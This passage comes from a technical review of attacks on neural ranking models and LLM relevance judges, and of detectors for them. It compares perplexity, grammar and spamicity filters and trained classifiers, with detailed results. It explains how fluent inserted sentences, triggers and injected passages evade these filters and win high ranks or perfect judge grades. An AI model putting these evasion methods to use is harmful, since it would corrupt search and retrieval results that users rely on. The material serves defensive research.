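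Ordinary text can also produce short bursts of high loss, as part numbers, street addresses, chemical names and foreign phrases do. Loss is also high at the start of almost any document, where the model has little context and where attackers usually put triggers. An operator can reduce both problems by comparing opening windows only with other openings, and by comparing each window with the rest of its page. The second comparison helps because a technical page may have high loss throughout, while a trigger raises it in one spot. A lone product code in ordinary prose would still cause a false alarm.

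Windowing doesn't help against a fluent inserted sentence, because no part of the sentence has a high loss.

### Acceptability classifiers and grammar checkers

A text can have fairly low perplexity and still be ungrammatical, so attack papers often test grammar separately. One method trains a language model such as RoBERTa on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of about 10,600 English sentences, mostly examples from linguistics publications, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. The trained model estimates the probability that a new text is acceptable, and the detector flags texts below a threshold such as 0.5.

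The classifier learns grammar without attack examples, but it is trained on single, complete sentences, whereas web pages are full of headings, lists and fragments. Scoring a long document as a whole could miss one bad sentence. Scoring each sentence and keeping the lowest score would give unmanipulated pages more chances to be wrongly flagged, as with windowed perplexity.

Grammar checkers such as Grammarly and LanguageTool count errors and suggest corrections. An operator could flag documents that exceed a set number of errors per 100 words and use the list of errors to explain each decision. But honest writers also make mistakes, so a small difference in error counts is a weak basis for removing a page. In the IDEM study, Chen and colleagues submitted 100 documents per attack to Grammarly, which found an average of 1.8 errors in the unedited passages and 2.4 in those edited by PAT.

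A commercial checker can also change or disappear. Grammarly withdrew its software development kit in January 2024, and Bigdeli and colleagues had to submit their EMPRA documents through its website instead.

### From swapped words to written sentences

Bigdeli and colleagues show what several attacks did to one passage about prenatal vitamins, which originally ranked 91st for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" The last column gives a CoLA classifier's classification.

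| Attack | Change to the passage | New rank | Perplexity | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 19.2 | Yes |
| PRADA | "provider" became "purveyor", "minerals" became "metallurgical" | 49 | 100.5 | No |
| Brittle-BERT | Opens with "aanatnat anyone canva taking" and other fragments | 1 | 95.2 | No |
| PAT | Opens with "no, if anyone could even take preca" | 1 | 33.8 | No |
| Pasted query | Opens with the query | 1 | 20.4 | Yes |
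| GPT-4 rewrite | New wording throughout | 33 | 49.7 | Yes |
| IDEM | Opens with "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." | 2 | 18.4 | Yes |
| EMPRA | Opens with a sentence saying that anyone can take them during pregnancy | 1 | 17.6 | Yes |

PAT's trigger raised the passage's perplexity by three-quarters to 33.8, which is still below the average for unmanipulated passages in the easier group. The IDEM and EMPRA sentences slightly lowered the perplexity. None of these tests would detect that IDEM's sentence is also false.

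In 2022, Wu and colleagues introduced PRADA, an attack in which the attacker sees only the ranks of documents, and compared it with keyword stuffing. They ran the OSD word score on MS MARCO documents edited either with PRADA or by overwriting a run of words with query terms.

| Spamicity threshold | Stuffed documents flagged (%) | PRADA documents flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 81.0 | 7.1 |
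| 0.065 | 93.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.050 | 99.4 | 19.2 |

PRADA evaded the spam test better than stuffing did, but the paper doesn't report how many unedited documents cross the same thresholds. Synonym swaps add few query terms, so some of the 19.2% may have scored above 0.050 before the attack.

In the later IDEM tests, PRADA's swaps raised the average perplexity of the easier passages from 37.3 to 94.4, and Grammarly found 5.5 errors per passage. A defender who used a fluency or grammar test instead of the spam test would have caught much of the manipulation that the spam test missed.

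The PAT attack from *Order-Disorder* (2022), which is also black-box, searches for fluent triggers and tests whether each could plausibly come before the text that follows. This made it much less conspicuous than Brittle-BERT, which looks only for tokens that raise the score. In the IDEM tests, PAT's average perplexity for the easier passages was less than half of Brittle-BERT's.

PAT's fluency made it much less effective, since it put far fewer of these passages into the top ten with the same trained surrogate. At that point, detectors could still rely on attackers having to choose between a strong trigger and a fairly natural one.

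IDEM (Chen et al., 2023) largely removed that trade-off by separating the writing from the ranking, again for an attacker who sees only ranks. It places the query before the document, with "It is known that" and a blank in between. BART, a language model that can fill gaps, then writes up to 500 candidate sentences of no more than 12 words each. BART does this without optimizing for a ranking score, which can lead to odd wording. A surrogate ranker helps choose which sentence to insert and where only after the candidates are written.

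With the trained surrogate, IDEM put more of the easier passages into the top ten than Brittle-BERT did, while their average perplexity fell slightly, from 37.3 to 36.4. For the harder passages, it rose from 50.5 to 54.9, compared with 154.4 for PRADA. Grammarly found about 2.3 errors per IDEM passage, close to PAT's 2.4 and not far above the 1.8 in unedited text. Chen and colleagues report no threshold or detection rate, but such small changes in average perplexity clearly give a filter little basis for separating edited passages from unedited ones.

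EMPRA (2024) also inserts fluent sentences, and its attacker can use a generic ranker instead of querying the target. Bigdeli and colleagues varied how much weight the attack gives to coherence over relevance. The attack's success stayed high at every weight up to 0.95 and dropped only when they ignored relevance completely, so an attacker can make the text fluent with little loss of success.

They also ran a CoLA classifier on 32 documents per attack. They report percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

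| Documents | Flagged, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT | 30 |
| PRADA | 22 |
| PAT | 17 |
| Pasted query | 17 |
| EMPRA | 9 |
| IDEM | 9 |
| Unedited | 7 |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 5 |

The classifier flagged only two more EMPRA documents than unedited ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It flagged fewer GPT-4 rewrites than unedited documents, so such a filter might remove legitimate pages while keeping machine-polished ones.

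Even the result for Brittle-BERT is of limited use when manipulated pages are rare, because most flagged pages would be false alarms. If 100 pages in a collection of 10,000 contained its triggers, at these rates the classifier would flag about 94 of them, along with some 2,170 unmanipulated pages. Only about one flagged page in 24 would be manipulated. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since it is based on 7 flagged pages out of 32, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%.

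**FSAP (2025).** *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* uses whole documents rather than inserted sentences. A language model writes them from up to three harmful examples, without querying the ranker. In tests on health questions from two TREC evaluations, they typically outranked more than 90% of the accurate documents when the examples came from other topics.

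The paper's only detector is GPT-4o, which is given each document and asked whether it is adversarial. The paper doesn't test spamicity, perplexity or acceptability. When GPT-4o had also written the documents, it flagged 17.1% of them on the 2020 questions and 5.7% on the 2021 questions. For documents written by a DeepSeek model, the rates were 2.1% and 3.5%. A simpler attack only told GPT-4o which false position to argue for, and the detector flagged more than half of its documents on the 2020 questions. Showing the model real examples of misinformation therefore seems to make its text look less suspicious.

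These rates come from one prompt and one judge, with no numerical threshold. They are for generated documents, so they don't show how often the same prompt would flag a legitimate health page.

In CRAFT (2026), the attacker sees only ranks. Bigdeli and colleagues filtered the training examples with two rules relevant to spam tests. The inserted sentence could not contain the query or answer it outright, but it had to include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked documents.

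On the held-out test queries, average perplexity was 45.1 for unedited passages and 42.5 for passages edited by the stronger version of CRAFT. Both sets averaged 2.2 LanguageTool errors per passage and an acceptability score of 0.8. Judging by these averages, the three fluency and grammar tests would not detect the edits.

Bigdeli and colleagues ran the OSD spamicity test on 100 documents per attack, at thresholds from 0.40 to 0.70. It flagged roughly as many CRAFT documents as unedited ones, but it flagged EMPRA and Attack-in-the-Chain documents more often. They attributed this to heavier insertions. EMPRA added about 30 tokens to an easier passage, compared with about 20 for CRAFT and about 12 for IDEM. A fluent sentence can still contain too many keywords, so spamicity detection, the oldest of the tests, caught some text that a perplexity test would have passed.

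The thresholds in the CRAFT and PRADA papers aren't comparable. In the PRADA paper, Wu and colleagues flag documents that score above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more, whereas the CRAFT paper warns that a higher threshold would flag too many honest documents. The two papers must be using different scales or rules, so an operator can't copy a threshold from either without checking how the code computes the score.

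### Evidence from tests that attackers chose

The table lists each paper's main stealth test. PAT's result comes from the EMPRA paper, and all other results come from the paper that introduced the attack.

| Attack | Attacker's access to the ranker | Test | Threshold | Attack documents flagged | Honest documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Ranks | Spamicity | 0.080 to 0.050 | 7.1% to 19.2% | Not reported |
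| PAT | Ranks | CoLA classifier | Not stated | 17 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| IDEM | Ranks | Perplexity, Grammarly | None | Averages only | Averages only |
| EMPRA | Ranks, or none with a generic ranker | CoLA classifier | Not stated | 9 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| FSAP | None | GPT-4o as judge | Yes or no | 5.7% to 17.1% | Not reported |
| CRAFT | Ranks, during training only | Spamicity | 0.40 to 0.70 | Close to honest documents | Plotted as a baseline |

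These stealth tests are all chosen by people who want their own attack to pass and who benefit if older attacks fail. EMPRA, for example, looked natural in its own paper but clumsy in the later CRAFT paper, which has several of the same authors and treats EMPRA as the method to beat. The EMPRA paper reports a Grammarly quality score of 79, against 83 for unedited text, and calls this a close match. In the CRAFT paper, LanguageTool found an average of 4.0 errors per EMPRA passage and 2.2 per unedited passage. Both results may be correct, since the tools and samples differ.

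The EMPRA paper's perplexity figures for PRADA, Brittle-BERT, PAT and IDEM match those in the IDEM paper to the decimal, so they count as one set of results. The CRAFT paper reports separate results from different queries: 118.4 for PRADA, 135.3 for Brittle-BERT and 54.7 for PAT, against 45.1 for unedited passages. The order is the same in both sets and the gaps are large, so it is fairly safe to conclude that perplexity can expose crude word swaps and unconstrained triggers in short passages.

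The evidence that fluent insertions are undetectable is much weaker. The papers show that these insertions pass a perplexity test averaged over the passage and a CoLA classifier not adapted to web text. The IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT papers don't report windowed perplexity, which would have been a harder test for PAT's triggers, and they don't train a detector on the attacks.

Human readers don't provide a reliable standard either. In the EMPRA study, two annotators judged whether documents looked normal (1) or manipulated (0). Unedited documents averaged just 0.50, while GPT-4's rewrites averaged 0.64. Since the annotators suspected half of the unedited documents, it doesn't mean much when a manipulated one passes as normal.

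An operator can fill the largest gap in this evidence, how often each test flags honest pages, by running all three tests on a few thousand trusted pages from their own collection. This requires no examples of attacks, and it would show how many pages each test flags at a given threshold and which kinds of honest page it would remove.

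## Classifiers trained on known attacks, and how they fail on new ones

Spam, fluency and grammar tests check for general signs of bad text. A defender who has examples of manipulated documents can instead train a classifier on them to detect whatever traces the attack leaves. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of the two approaches. They tested every detector on the same documents and counted how often each one wrongly flagged an unmanipulated document.

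### Building the benchmark

The benchmark uses 50,000 training queries from the MS MARCO passage collection, plus 6,979 others for validation and testing. For each query, BM25 retrieved up to 1,000 candidates and a MiniLM re-ranker ranked them. Chen and colleagues then picked passages at random from ranks 51 to 1,000 and used a different one for each of three black-box attacks: PRADA (synonym swaps), PAT (a short trigger at the start) and IDEM (an inserted fluent sentence).

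The benchmark included an edited passage only if the re-ranker placed it higher than the original. This rule excluded 7% of the PRADA passages in the training set, 5% of the PAT passages and 0.3% of the IDEM passages.

| Manipulated passages for | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 46,372 | 47,698 | 49,827 | 143,897 |
| Validation | 3,267 | 3,341 | 3,471 | 10,079 |
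| Testing | 3,255 | 3,338 | 3,472 | 10,065 |

The attacks use the same collection, queries, re-ranker and surrogate, so if a classifier trained on one attack misses another, the likely reason is that the two edit documents differently. One weakness is that an attack counts as successful even if it raises a document by only one place. Chen and colleagues warn that some documents, probably those edited by PRADA, may not rise at all on another machine because their score gains are so small.

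The comparison covers seven detectors. Three are the text tests: OSD spamicity, GPT-2 perplexity and a CoLA acceptability classifier. The other four are BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, each in one version that reads only the document and another that also reads the query. Training shows the classifier original passages (y = 0) and edited ones (y = 1), and minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

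where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the passage is manipulated. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a passage that really is manipulated and 2.30 for an honest one. By default, the classifier flags anything with p above 0.5.

Although the text tests were not trained on manipulated passages, they also used some information from the attacks, because Chen and colleagues chose each test's threshold to give the best accuracy on the training set.

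### Point-wise detection

A point-wise detector judges one document at a time. The test set pairs each manipulated passage with its original, so a detector that flags nothing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for thresholds and classifiers fitted to all three attacks.

| Detector | All attacks | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | Honest passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 59.2 | 48.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 28.5 |
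| Perplexity | 61.4 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| Acceptability | 73.1 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 26.2 |
| BERT, document only | 95.0 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 4.2 |
| BERT, with query | 97.2 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 |
| RoBERTa, document only | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 1.6 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 0.5 |

Each text test flagged more than a quarter of the unmanipulated passages, and each was ineffective against one attack. Perplexity was useful against PRADA but almost useless against IDEM, flagging 27.6% of IDEM's passages and 26.1% of their originals. Spamicity did best on IDEM, whose sentences add query keywords. On PRADA it was slightly worse than guessing, probably because replacing an important word with a synonym can remove a keyword.

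The classifiers were far more accurate on every attack. RoBERTa with the query correctly classified 99.4% of the documents, so detecting attacks that the defender already has examples of looks nearly solved.

### Transfer to an attack missing from training

Chen and colleagues also trained each classifier on one attack and tested it on the others. RoBERTa trained on PRADA scored 99.8% on PRADA, 50.1% on PAT and 49.9% on IDEM. Half the test passages are unmanipulated, so a classifier that flags nothing would score 50%. RoBERTa caught 13 of the 3,338 PAT passages and none of the 3,472 IDEM passages.

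The next table shows the percentage of manipulated passages that two of the classifiers caught.

| Classifier | Trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Honest passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, document only | PRADA | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa, document only | PAT | 11.6 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa, document only | IDEM | 2.2 | 11.7 | 96.1 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa, document only | All three | 99.6 | 99.9 | 93.6 | 1.6 |
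| BERT, with query | PRADA | 92.6 | 21.4 | 14.9 | 2.4 |
| BERT, with query | PAT | 1.0 | 99.6 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| BERT, with query | IDEM | 1.2 | 46.1 | 98.3 | 1.1 |
| BERT, with query | All three | 90.3 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 1.3 |

An operator would have trouble noticing this failure. The PRADA classifier hardly ever flags an unmanipulated page, so publishers don't complain, and it still catches PRADA documents while missing those from the new attack.

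Classifiers probably fail on new attacks because training rewards any cue that separates the two classes, however superficial. In the prenatal vitamins example, PRADA left phrases such as "you are took", while PAT opened the passage with a lower-case "no, if anyone". A case-sensitive model like RoBERTa could detect many manipulated passages from details like these, but an attacker could remove them with a grammar checker. This explanation is partly a guess, since Chen and colleagues don't report which features their classifiers used, but it would explain why RoBERTa beat BERT on a known attack and sometimes did much worse on an unknown one.

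Transfer from IDEM to PAT was the main exception. When trained only on IDEM and given the query, BERT caught 46% of PAT's passages and RoBERTa caught 37%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two attacks are similar, as both add text to a passage. Similarity alone can't explain the result, because transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Perhaps PAT's awkward triggers give a classifier an easy cue that IDEM lacks, while IDEM's fluent sentences require it to learn something more general, such as whether added text fits the query better than it fits the passage. If so, defenders should train on the least conspicuous attacks they can find, though one pair of attacks is weak evidence for this.

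The acceptability test transferred better because only its threshold has to be fitted. With a threshold chosen on PRADA, it caught 82% of PAT's passages and 39% of IDEM's, but it also flagged 22% of unmanipulated passages.

The benchmark has no experiment in which classifiers are trained on two attacks and tested on the third. Such an experiment would better match the situation of a real operator, who would train on every available attack and then encounter a new one. The classifiers trained on all three attacks performed well on all three, but that doesn't show how well they would detect a fourth.

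*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) later reported similar results on different kinds of text. It compares two classifiers that detect passages with injected sentences, one trained on sentences from MS MARCO and the other on sentences from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements. The ToxiGen classifier was better than the MS MARCO classifier at recognizing ToxiGen injections but worse at recognizing other injections.

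*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) evaluates a content score calibrated on a few families of spam. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.85 for heavy keyword stuffing, which was part of the calibration, but only 0.41 to 0.52 for three kinds of spam that weren't (injected links, keywords scattered through the text and boilerplate padding). The score is mainly designed to be hard to inflate, so this is a less direct test than the Chen benchmark. A simple measure of repeated tokens, with no fitting, reached an AUC of 1.0 on heavy stuffing, so a defender may not need a trained model for an attack with such an obvious trace.

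### List-wise detection

No search engine has equal numbers of honest and manipulated documents, though that balance is convenient for training. For list-wise detection, Chen and colleagues put up to three manipulated passages into each query's list of BM25 candidates. The detector removes the passages it flags before re-ranking, and MRR@10 measures the result. Every detector in the table was trained on all three attacks.

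| Detector | Threshold | MRR@10 | Manipulated passages caught (%) | Honest passages flagged (%) | Relevant passages discarded per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.392 | – | – | – |
| Attack, no detector | – | 0.360 | – | – | – |
| Spamicity | 0.16 | 0.122 | 46.9 | 30.3 | 74 |
| Perplexity | 44.0 | 0.273 | 49.3 | 26.2 | 31 |
| Acceptability | 0.67 | 0.304 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 26 |
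| BERT, document only | 0.50 | 0.379 | 94.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| BERT, document only | 0.99 | 0.386 | 90.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| BERT, with query | 0.50 | 0.280 | 95.7 | 2.0 | 29 |
| BERT, with query | 0.99 | 0.335 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 15 |
| RoBERTa, document only | 0.50 | 0.384 | 97.7 | 1.6 | 2 |
| RoBERTa, document only | 0.99 | 0.385 | 96.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.50 | 0.345 | 99.2 | 0.8 | 13 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.99 | 0.356 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 10 |

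All three text filters hurt the ranking more than the attack did. The attack lowered MRR@10 by 0.032, and the spamicity filter lowered it by another 0.238. Chen and colleagues then looked for the thresholds that gave the best ranking on the validation queries, but those thresholds effectively switched the filters off. At its best threshold, 472, the perplexity filter caught 1.2% of the manipulated passages and left MRR@10 at 0.360.

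Only the classifiers that read the document alone improved the ranking. RoBERTa at the 0.99 threshold recovered about four-fifths of the ranking quality lost to the attack. BERT did slightly better (0.3856 against 0.3852), even though it missed nearly three times as many manipulated passages.

The manipulated passages that BERT missed did little harm to its MRR, which ignores anything below the first relevant document. Each query's list had nearly three manipulated passages on average, but the more sensitive classifiers found only about 0.4 per query above the relevant one. The others did not affect the metric. They could still matter to a searcher who reads past the first good result, or to an AI system that uses the top ten passages to write an answer.

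Some false alarms also raise MRR. If an unmanipulated but irrelevant passage ranks first and the relevant one second, wrongly discarding the first raises the query's reciprocal rank from 0.5 to 1. At the 0.50 threshold, RoBERTa without the query discarded an average of 0.40 manipulated and 0.25 unmanipulated passages from above the relevant one, so more than a third of the removals that raised its score were mistakes. MS MARCO usually marks only one passage per query as relevant, and some of the discarded passages may well have answered the question. The recovery to 0.385 therefore probably overstates how much of the damage the classifier repaired.

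### Why the query makes a classifier discard relevant documents

Giving RoBERTa the query raised its point-wise accuracy from 98.0% to 99.4%. In the list-wise test, the same change reduced MRR@10 from 0.384 to 0.345, which is worse than doing nothing about the attack.

The problem seems to start with the training examples. The unmanipulated passages come from ranks 51 to 1,000, so most of them match the query poorly. The manipulated ones are the same passages after an edit designed to make them match it better. For the query "how long to boil an egg", an unmanipulated example might be a passage on egg farming, and the manipulated version would add a sentence about boiling times. A classifier that is given the query can do well by learning that a close match means manipulation. Chen and colleagues say the detector then works more like a relevance scorer.

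The point-wise test can't show this because its unmanipulated passages come from the same low ranks. Only the list-wise test includes passages that actually explain how long to boil an egg, and these look much like attacks to the classifier.

The errors fit this explanation. Without the query as input, RoBERTa flagged 1.6% of honest passages and lost about two relevant passages per 100 queries, roughly as expected if relevance had no effect on its mistakes. With the query, it flagged 0.8% of honest passages but lost 13 relevant ones per 100 queries. The spamicity filter had a similar bias, because relevant text repeats the words that a stuffing detector looks for. It discarded 74 relevant passages per 100 queries and 30% of honest passages overall.

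Chen and colleagues conclude that a classifier should read only the document, without the query. Another possible remedy, which they did not test, is to add relevant, unmanipulated passages to the training set so that the classifier can't identify manipulated documents just by their close match to the query. The query might then help detection, since a fluent inserted sentence often matches it better than the surrounding text does.

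### Three manipulated documents among a thousand

In a mostly honest list, false alarms can outnumber catches even for an accurate classifier. The share of discarded documents that really were manipulated is the detector's precision:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Here π is the proportion of manipulated documents in the list, TPR is the proportion of these the detector catches, and FPR is the false-positive rate.

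Take a list of 1,000 candidates with three manipulated documents, and RoBERTa without the query at its default threshold. It is right about 98.4% of honest documents and 97.7% of manipulated ones:

- 997 × 0.016 = 16.0 honest documents discarded
- 3 × 0.977 = 2.9 manipulated documents caught

Precision is 2.9 / 18.9, or 15.5%. If every list is full, this comes to about 56,000 removals of honest passages and 9,800 of manipulated ones over the 3,489 test queries.

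At the stricter threshold of 0.99, the classifier is right about 98.8% of honest documents and 96.8% of manipulated ones:

- 997 × 0.012 = 12.0 honest documents discarded
- 3 × 0.968 = 2.9 manipulated documents caught

The stricter setting raises precision to 19.5%. Per 100 queries, it discards about 400 fewer honest documents and misses only about three more manipulated ones, so it is the better choice. Still, about four out of five of the documents it discards are honest.

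The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3% before half of the discarded documents were manipulated ones. A threshold above 0.99 might help. Chen and colleagues searched in steps of 0.01, so they tested none between 0.99 and 1. But three-quarters of the unmanipulated passages that RoBERTa flagged at a threshold of 0.50 also scored above 0.99.

Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. A detector that flags nothing in such a list is 99.7% accurate, and the spamicity filter got the same score at a threshold where it caught no manipulated documents. AUC doesn't reflect the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common manipulation is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects the problem to the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how likely something is from a test result while ignoring how rare it was to begin with.

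The tradeoff is much worse for an unfamiliar attack, because the classifier still raises false alarms but misses most of the manipulated documents. If RoBERTa were trained only on IDEM and the list contained three PAT documents, it would discard about 26 unmanipulated documents per query and catch one manipulated document every three queries.

An unfamiliar collection could be just as damaging. The classifiers in *Illusions of Relevance* wrongly flagged about 3% and nearly 13% of unmanipulated passages from FiQA, a set of financial questions and answers. At those rates, a list of 1,000 unmanipulated passages would lose about 30 or 130. The Chen benchmark uses only MS MARCO passages for training and testing, so its 1.6% may be optimistic for other sites. Full web pages would add to the problem because BERT and RoBERTa process at most 512 tokens at a time, so a page of 1,129 words would have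 to be split into about three pieces. If the errors were independent, a 1.2% rate for each piece would become about 3.6% for the page.

The rate of three manipulated documents per thousand comes from the benchmark, and the real rate could be higher. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) looked for generative engine optimization, which means editing web pages so that AI search engines will select and cite them. Their detector flagged 898 of 10,095 pages from real search results, or 8.9%. If 89 of every 1,000 documents were manipulated, the RoBERTa classifier's score of 0.99 would be quite good.

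| Classifier and list | Manipulated, per 1,000 | Caught | Honest documents discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all three attacks, threshold 0.50 | 3 | 2.9 | 16 | 15.5% |
| Trained on all three attacks, threshold 0.99 | 3 | 2.9 | 12 | 19.5% |
| Trained on IDEM, facing PAT, threshold 0.50 | 3 | 0.35 | 26 | 1.3% |
| Trained on all three attacks, threshold 0.99 | 89 | 86 | 11 | 89% |

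The last row is a best case because it assumes that the classifier recognizes the edits. The 8.9% is also uncertain, and Chu and colleagues present it as an estimate. On their benchmark, even their improved detector's false-positive rates for AI-written and human-written honest pages differed by 10.8 percentage points. The rate for one of those groups must therefore be at least 10.8%, which is higher than the share of real pages that the detector flagged, so many of the 898 pages could be false alarms. Also, not every optimized page is manipulated in the sense of ranking higher than it deserves.

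An operator can reduce the harm from false positives by running the classifier later in the pipeline. If it checks only the first ten results after re-ranking, a 1.2% false-positive rate means a false alarm in about one query in nine, compared with 12 honest documents lost on every query when it runs earlier. Manipulated documents should also be more concentrated in those ten results, because they are designed to rank highly. The operator would need to check any documents that move up to replace removed ones, and could demote flagged documents instead of deleting them.

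### Benchmarks and attacks since 2023

The survey by Liu and colleagues adopted the Chen benchmark's detection measures, including the number of relevant documents discarded. Some later evaluations measure harm to unmanipulated pages more strictly. *SCI-Defense*, whose detector uses a language model to score persuasive writing, sets its thresholds on separate validation queries and counts how many unmanipulated items each defence pushes out of the top three. It also counts an attack as blocked only if the attack would otherwise have succeeded, so catching harmless edits like PRADA's smallest gains does not raise a detector's score. Its false-positive rate of 1.2% happens to match RoBERTa's at the 0.99 threshold, but its lists have about ten candidates, so it flags roughly one unmanipulated item for every eight or nine queries.

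*GEO-Bench* (2026) extended the comparison to 15 ways of manipulating LLM rankers and found that no single filter, at a fixed false-positive rate, removed all the effective ones. Researchers have since trained other classifiers on text that language models wrote or rewrote.

The attacks in the Chen benchmark now look dated. Chen and colleagues designed the dataset so that others could add attacks to it, but the papers on EMPRA, FSAP and CRAFT test their documents in other ways. Bigdeli and colleagues, for example, describe CRAFT's edits as "resistant to classifier-based detection", but their classifier is the CoLA model, which was not trained on ranking attacks. In the Chen benchmark, a similar test caught 45% of IDEM's passages, while RoBERTa trained on IDEM caught 96%. CRAFT could also be much easier to detect once a defender has samples of it. A defender could test this with the code,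 trained models and prompts that Bigdeli and colleagues have released.

### The threat setting: a defender with samples

The four questions about a detector's threat setting have fairly clear answers for these classifiers.

| Question | Classifiers in the Chen benchmark |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker know about the ranker? | Ranks, which the attacker uses to train a surrogate |
| What does the attacker know about the detector? | Nothing |
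| What access does the detector have to the ranker? | None; it reads the document, and the query in one version |
| Which attacks did the detector see in training? | All three in the main tests, one in the transfer tests |

To train a classifier, the defender needs samples of the attack, whatever access the attacker had to the ranker. If a white-box attack has public code, the defender can run it, label the output and train on it. An attacker with no access to the ranker may still get past the classifier with a kind of edit that is missing from the training set. Whether an attack is white-box, gray-box or black-box is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will catch it.

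Defenders can get training examples by running published attacks against their own ranker, which is easier for them than for an outsider because they don't need a surrogate. They can also save manipulated pages that reviewers have found, although these will mostly be attacks that people already notice. Neither source covers a method that its inventor keeps private. *RAGuard* gives classifiers' dependence on labelled examples as a reason to use a filter that needs none.

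It is also unclear how closely the training samples must match the documents a classifier will face. Every manipulated passage in the Chen benchmark targeted the same re-ranker and was built using the same surrogate. A classifier trained on them might miss PRADA documents built for a different ranker, since PRADA uses the surrogate's gradients to select which words to replace. The grammatical mistakes would probably be similar, though, so the classifier might still catch them. Before relying on the classifier, a defender could run the same attack against a second ranker and test the classifier on the results.

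## Classifiers for fluent injected and rewritten text

The synonym swaps and triggers in the Chen benchmark often left mistakes that a classifier could learn to spot. Language models can now inject sentences and rewrite whole documents without such mistakes, so a classifier needs other evidence, such as a sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings or patterns typical of pages optimized for search. It could also learn to recognize AI writing, but this is a poor substitute because many legitimate publishers now write with AI.

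### Injecting text that has nothing to do with the query

Tamber and Lin, in *Illusions of Relevance*, study an attacker who wants searchers to see an arbitrary message, such as an advert or a piece of misinformation. The attacker adds one passage to the collection and has no access to the model's weights. There are three kinds of injection:

- Query injection adds the whole query to an unrelated passage.
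- Keyword injection adds only the query's main words.
- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence to a passage that already ranks highly.

In the first two, the attacker adds text to raise the document's ranking, as in most attacks on rankers. In sentence injection, the document's ranking comes from its original text, and the added sentence is the attacker's message.

Tamber and Lin attacked five dense retrievers, four re-rankers and two LLM judges, which are language models that grade a passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The table gives results for BGE-large (a retriever), MonoT5-large (a re-ranker) and GPT-4o (a judge). The added text is at the start of the passage unless stated otherwise.

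| Injection | Retriever, top five (%) | Re-ranker, top five (%) | Judge, perfect grade (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, once | 1.4 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Query, three times | 34.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| Keywords, three times | 15.1 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Random sentence | 56.3 | 42.1 | 53.2 |
| Random sentence, at the end | 76.3 | 88.0 | 30.6 |
| Random sentence in a 200-word passage by GPT-4o | 72.8 | 69.3 | 100.0 |

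GPT-4o ignored the stuffed queries but gave a perfect grade to about half of the passages that opened with a random sentence, although its instructions reserve that grade for passages "dedicated to the query". The retriever BGE-large placed passages containing toxic sentences in the top five 79.4% of the time, compared with 70.1% for those with random sentences of similar length.

The last row matters because an attacker doesn't have to find a passage that already ranks well. A language model can write one.

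Tamber and Lin tried a stricter prompt, which helped only partly. It told GPT-4o, the judge, not to give a perfect grade to any passage with unrelated content. Among passages for the 2019 TREC queries with random sentences injected, the share given a perfect grade fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, but 89.5% still got at least a 2. The prompt also told GPT-4o to give harmful and irrelevant content a zero, which seems to have worked better. The share of passages with toxic sentences that got at least a 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. The stricter prompt also moved GPT-4o's grades further from those of human graders.

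### Two classifiers with different injected sentences

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to filter out injected passages. Both use ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and neither needs access to the ranker. For each training query, they made passages with query or keyword injection and passages with sentence injection, choosing the position and number of insertions at random. The classifiers differ only in the source of the injected sentences, which is MS MARCO for one and the toxic ToxiGen collection for the other.

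| Passages tested | Classifier trained on | Honest passages flagged (%) | Query injections missed (%) | Random sentences missed (%) | Toxic sentences missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (2019 queries) | MS MARCO | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MS MARCO (2019 queries) | ToxiGen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 0.5 |
| FiQA (finance) | MS MARCO | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| FiQA (finance) | ToxiGen | 12.6 | 3.0 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
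| SciFact (science) | MS MARCO | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| SciFact (science) | ToxiGen | 1.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | MS MARCO | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | ToxiGen | 1.2 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 5.3 |

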